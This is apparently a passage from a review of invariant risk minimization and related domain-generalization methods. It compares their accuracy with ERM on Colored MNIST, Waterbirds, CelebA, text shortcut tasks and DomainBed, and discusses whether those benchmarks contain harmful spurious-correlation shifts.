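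Ahuja and colleagues measured test accuracy on this version and on the variant with clean labels:

| Version | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels, partially informative shape | 16.8% | 67.0% | 50.2% | 67.7% |
| Clean labels, fully informative shape | 60.3% | 61.5% | 71.8% | 71.8% |

With noisy labels, ERM's accuracy was close to the color-only result, and IRM's was within 8 points of the limit for shape. With clean labels, IRM and ERM had about the same accuracy, and the information bottleneck added 10 to 12 points. These results agree with the linear theory. On the noisy version, the bottleneck alone raised ERM's accuracy by 33 points, though IB-ERM was still 17 points behind IRM. The theory offers no guarantee in this case and does not explain the gain.

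The distinction was less useful for predicting results on more natural images. Ahuja and colleagues assumed that the invariant features are fully informative in both the wildlife-camera photographs of Beery and colleagues and a set of object images from COCO, because people had labelled both. IB-ERM did best on both, as predicted. The theory would also predict no difference between IRM and ERM on either dataset, but IRM did better on the wildlife images (54.6% versus 49.8%) and worse on COCO (18.5% versus 22.7%). Neither gap is strong evidence, because the standard deviations were as large as 4 points on the wildlife images and 10 on COCO.

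### More diverse environments

Zhou and colleagues tested whether invariance methods improve when environments differ more. Besides Colored MNIST, they used two image sets in which a known attribute correlates with the label. Waterbirds combines photographs of water and land birds with water or land backgrounds. CelebA contains celebrity faces, and the task is to recognize blond hair, which is much more common among the women in the set. The table shows worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and attribute where the model does worst, at low and high diversity:

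| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 54% → 76% | 61% → 84% | not tested |
| CelebA | 76% → 89% | 82% → 90% | 85% → 91% |
| Waterbirds | 68% → 84% | 74% → 86% | 79% → 87% |

"Diversity" has a different meaning in these experiments than in the theory, so the numbers don't directly confirm it. In the theory, the separation parameter $\gamma$ measures how much the spurious features vary between environments. For CelebA and Waterbirds, Zhou and colleagues instead lowered the spurious correlation shared by all environments from 0.9 to 0. This makes the spurious attribute less useful to any method, and ERM gained more than IRM on both datasets. On Waterbirds, IRM's lead over ERM shrank from 6 points to 2.

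The Colored MNIST experiment is closer to the theory because it varies the difference in color reliability between environments from 0 to 0.8. But a difference of 0.8 is possible only if color predicts opposite labels in two environments. If those environments are equally large, their color correlations mostly cancel in the pooled data, so ERM also benefits. IRM's lead of 7 points at a difference of zero probably comes from training or tuning, because the invariance constraint cannot rule color out when its reliability is the same in every environment.

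Zhou and colleagues also propose a check that needs no test data. For each feature in the last hidden layer of an ERM network, they calculate the correlation with the label in every environment and subtract the lowest value from the highest. The median difference on Waterbirds was 0.22 at low diversity and 0.42 at high diversity. It rose with worst-group accuracy on all three datasets, but each dataset had only two settings, so this does not show how well the check would predict performance on a new problem.

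More data also reduced the advantage of knowing which feature to ignore. On Colored MNIST with 500 training images, an oracle trained on grayscale images was 82% accurate in the new environment, compared with 72% for IRM and 69% for ERM. With 2,000 images, the accuracies were 93%, 91% and 90%.

Accuracy could not reach 93% if a quarter of the test labels were wrong, so this version must have cleaner labels than the original. If the training labels are equally clean, shape predicts the label almost perfectly, which would explain why more data helps ERM catch up. The oracle also had an easier input, so its lead at small sample sizes does not prove that the invariant features are computationally hard to find.

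### Removing spurious directions from learned features

The subspace-recovery algorithms of Wang and colleagues assume a linear model, so they cannot work directly on pixels. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a neural network first, extracted its hidden features, and replaced only the final linear layer. ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov fitted the new layer after looking for feature directions whose class averages or covariances stay the same across environments. In addition to the two image sets, they used MultiNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another and negation words are the misleading cue. These are the worst-group accuracies:

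| Dataset and original training | Original final layer | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA, ERM | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI, ERM | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 91.0% |

The ERM network for Waterbirds had evidently learned a good deal about the birds, but its final layer relied too much on the background. Replacing that layer closed about 20 points of the 28-point gap between ERM and group DRO. A linear model therefore usefully describes how the network combines its features, even though the features are nonlinear functions of the image.

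With only two backgrounds as environments, the averages for one class differ along a single direction. ISR-Mean can detect only that direction, yet removing it gained 13 points. The remaining gap could come from background information in other directions or from bird features that ERM never learned.

The linear model fits less well in other cases. When Wang and colleagues used features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images with captions, ISR-Mean raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 53.0% to 71.8%, but ISR-Cov reached only 55.8%. A linear classifier fitted to the same features with more weight on the rare groups reached 82.5%, so the best way to use background labels may be simpler than subspace recovery.

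These tests are also less demanding than the toy models. The test images contain the same four combinations of bird and background as the training images, so there is no new environment. Wang and colleagues also stopped the original training at the point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. They found that ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% when only 10% of the training images had background labels.

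### Shortcuts in text

The clearest recent evidence for IRM comes from text. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tested IRM on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, with a cue that came from the label, from a confounder or from selective sampling. In every experiment, the pretrained language model DistilBERT turned each text into 768 fixed features, and training changed only a linear classifier on top.

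After the cue reversed, IRM was more accurate than ERM in all nine combinations of dataset and cue, by between 6.9 and 58.1 percentage points. It averaged 72.0%, compared with 39.5% for ERM. IRM was less accurate in all nine cases on validation texts that resembled the training data, averaging 77.8% compared with ERM's 83.0%. With these averages, IRM is more accurate overall if more than about 14% of future texts come from the reversed condition.

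Two training environments were enough even though the classifier had 768 inputs. This fits the linear theory if the cue, usually a single binary variable, occupies only one or a few of those dimensions. IRM improved as the cue's strength differed more between environments, and it behaved like ERM when the strength did not differ.

The paper then used biographies in which gender correlates with profession, with no words inserted. In the training environments, gender matched the stereotype for the profession 99% and 80% of the time, and the test set reversed the correlation. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. The gain was larger for similar professions, whose biographies provide fewer other cues. But for attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM reached only 47.1%, below chance. The gender cue occurs naturally, but the researchers set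 its strength and reversed it by resampling the biographies.

Removing a cue is harder when it carries meaning of its own. In another experiment, the researchers inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. ERM was 87.0% accurate when the name matched the review's sentiment and 57.4% when it didn't. A strong IRM penalty reduced this gap from 29.6 points to 5.5, but also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%.

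How researchers divide the data into environments also matters. The same paper describes earlier work on MultiNLI in which IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, but did better when they were built to differ in the strength of a known bias. The paper's own experiments all kept the language model fixed. When the whole network is trained, the theory of overparameterized models suggests that a penalty could lose much of its effect once the network fits every training example.

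### When the assumed invariance is wrong

IRM requires a stable relation from features to label, but other causal structures require other kinds of stability. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) developed a method that chooses among three conditions: a stable distribution of the features given the label, of the label given the features, or of the features alone. During training, the method measures how far its current representation violates each condition and gives the most weight to the one it violates least.

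On Colored MNIST with a correlation flip, this method was 45.2% accurate, compared with 27.2% for ERM and 21.3% for IRM. Behnam and Wang attribute IRM's low accuracy to it enforcing the wrong invariance for this task, where the label produces the color.

That explanation is doubtful. In the two-bit model, the shape satisfies both IRM's condition and the one Behnam and Wang consider correct, so IRM's constraint does not exclude the right answer. The CIRCE method, which always enforces their condition, reached only 10.3% accuracy, almost exactly that of a network that uses color alone. The difference between IRM and ERM is also small compared with the standard deviations of 13 and 11 points across five runs.

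A weak penalty is another possible explanation. If the task has the original label noise, then in the two-bit model with logistic loss, the shape rule has a lower IRMv1 objective than the pooled ERM solution only when the penalty weight is above about 62. Behnam and Wang list weights of at most 5. They chose the weight by accuracy in the test environment, and even their own method remained below chance.

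The invariance assumption can also fail because the environment changes how the label depends on its causes. For example, hospitals may apply different criteria for the same diagnosis. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, studied such a case with a version of Colored MNIST in which color really affects the label. Let $r$ be the size of this effect. For a red or green digit, the probability of a positive label is

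$$a \pm r \;\text{ if the digit is even}, \qquad b \pm r \;\text{ if it is odd}$$

with the plus sign for one color and the minus sign for the other. The training environments have $r$ equal to 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The color with the plus sign appears on 5/8 of even digits and 3/8 of odd ones.

Suppose that $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.6$. At $r = 0.15$, the most accurate rule predicts a positive label for the plus color, whatever the digit. A rule that uses only the digit is less accurate, but it does much better if the effect of color reverses:

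| Rule | $r = 0.15$ | $r = -0.15$ |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 62.5% | 32.5% |
| Even or odd digit | 56.3% | 63.8% |

Discarding color is therefore a mistake if new environments resemble the training ones, but sensible if its effect may reverse. Slavutsky and Blei aim for good average performance over environments drawn from the same population as the training ones, whereas IRM is motivated by the worst case. Their model gives each environment its own random offset and averages over the possible offsets when predicting. It came closer to the best possible accuracy than ERM, IRM and other invariance methods in every test environment, including the reversed ones.

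They also tested it on four molecular-screening tasks whose environments were groups of molecules with a common core structure. It was the most accurate method on all four. IRM was more accurate than ERM on three and less accurate on the fourth, but most of those differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

### Benchmarks where ERM is hard to beat

Broad tests on natural data have been much less favorable to IRM. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets with a common procedure for training and tuning. A typical dataset contains several domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of objects. Each method is trained on all but one domain and tested on the remaining one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ERM was hard to beat. According to *Are We Making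 Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed's tests of 14 algorithms showed that most gains in earlier papers came from inconsistent evaluation.

Newer results for IRM on these datasets are similar. Behnam and Wang report the following averages with a fixed pretrained image network:

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Behnam and Wang's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
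| VLCS | 74.3% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| OfficeHome | 56.5% | 56.1% | 59.6% |

Training the whole network on PACS and testing it on photographs gave about 95% accuracy for all three methods. This is an easy case because the network's original training images were also photographs.

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average accuracies on PACS of 83.8% for ERM and 81.1% for IRM. IRM trailed ERM most on sketches, with 71.1% against 77.1%. Several newer methods beat ERM in the same comparison, with averages of up to 87.3%. The two best use mixture-of-experts networks, which send different inputs through different parts of the model, so their advantage may come from the architecture rather than a better training objective.

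Results on medical data are similar. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shifts to clinical records and found that invariance methods beat ERM by a significant margin only when the spurious correlation was extreme. In that case, ERM relied entirely on the spurious cue and fell below chance when the correlation flipped. The invariance methods did better, but still far worse than a model trained without the cue.

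A pattern called "accuracy on the line" also challenges the toy models. Across many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data like the training set also tend to be more accurate on shifted data. If models often gained accuracy by exploiting harmful spurious features, the more accurate ones should frequently do worse after a shift.

Nastl and Hardt (2024) found something similar for tabular data. In 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health and employment, models that used all available features were more accurate than models restricted to causal features, both in the original setting and in new ones. This can happen when a cause is unmeasured, as in the earlier example, where a proxy that does not cause the target improved predictions even after some shifts.

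### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that these benchmarks rarely contain the shifts that invariance methods are designed for. They attribute both ERM's success and accuracy on the line to spurious correlations not changing harmfully enough in the test data.

The Gaussian worked example makes the argument concrete. Take the score $2z_c + wz_e$, where a larger $w$ means more reliance on the spurious feature. The spurious mean is 2 in training, 1 in a test environment with a weaker correlation, and −2 after a flip:

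| Weight $w$ | Accuracy in training environment | Weaker correlation | Correlation flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 96.3% | 91.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 24.0% |
| 4 (ERM) | 98.7% | 91.0% | 9.0% |

With the weaker correlation, every classifier that uses the spurious feature beats the invariant one, and higher training accuracy mostly goes with higher test accuracy. After the flip, the order reverses completely. A benchmark that only weakens the correlation would therefore favor ERM even if the spurious feature were unstable, and would be of little use for predicting performance under a flip.

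The datasets in DomainBed seem closer to the weaker-correlation case. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that, apart from Colored MNIST, they were not designed to test spurious correlations. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) adds that features such as artistic style identify the domain but usually do not correlate with the class. Even without a misleading cue, a model trained to recognize dogs in photographs may struggle with sketches because their lines and textures are unfamiliar. Ignoring an unstable feature would not solve that problem.

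Benchmarks may also be too easy for current models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains within standard benchmarks are not well separated and that CLIP does well on these benchmarks without further training. The paper suggests that CLIP may have seen some of the images during pretraining. If so, high scores could reflect familiarity with the test domain rather than robustness to a shift.

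Average accuracy can also hide harmful shifts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched benchmark test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, sometimes covering more than half of the test set. A search over many examples can find a negative relationship by chance, but the examples in each group shared recognizable content, which makes that explanation less likely. The result makes accuracy on the line weaker evidence that harmful correlations are absent, though models with higher in-distribution accuracy still do better on the full test set.

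### Evidence that would settle the dispute

For a single benchmark, the most direct test is to compare ERM with an oracle that cannot use the suspected feature. In Colored MNIST, the oracle is trained on grayscale images. For photographs of birds, it could be trained on images with the background removed. If the oracle is more accurate in the test environment, relying on the feature is harmful and an invariance method could improve on ERM. If ERM is more accurate, the benchmark cannot show a benefit from ignoring that feature. The comparison has to account for any useful information lost by altering the inputs, such as the color of a bird's feathers.

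When nobody knows which feature to remove, the relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy provides less direct evidence. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* derives that, for a benchmark to be informative, the noncausal correlations must reverse or become much less reliable at test time. Benchmarks with such a reversal do not show strong accuracy on the line. But models differ in general quality, and a better network may extract both the invariant and the spurious features more accurately. Comparing models that share an architecture and pretraining data but differ in their reliance on the suspected feature would separate these effects.

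Benchmarks chosen because they contain reversals can't show how often reversals occur in practice. Estimating that frequency requires data from many hospitals, camera sites or time periods, selected before anyone knows how the methods perform on them. Researchers could then measure how often a cue weakens, disappears or reverses, and compare ERM with invariance methods tuned without access to the test environments. In the text experiments, IRM would have higher average accuracy than ERM if at least about one text in seven came from the reversed condition. If reversals were much rarer, ERM would be more accurate on average even if IRM removed the cue, though a user concerned with the worst environment might still prefer IRM.
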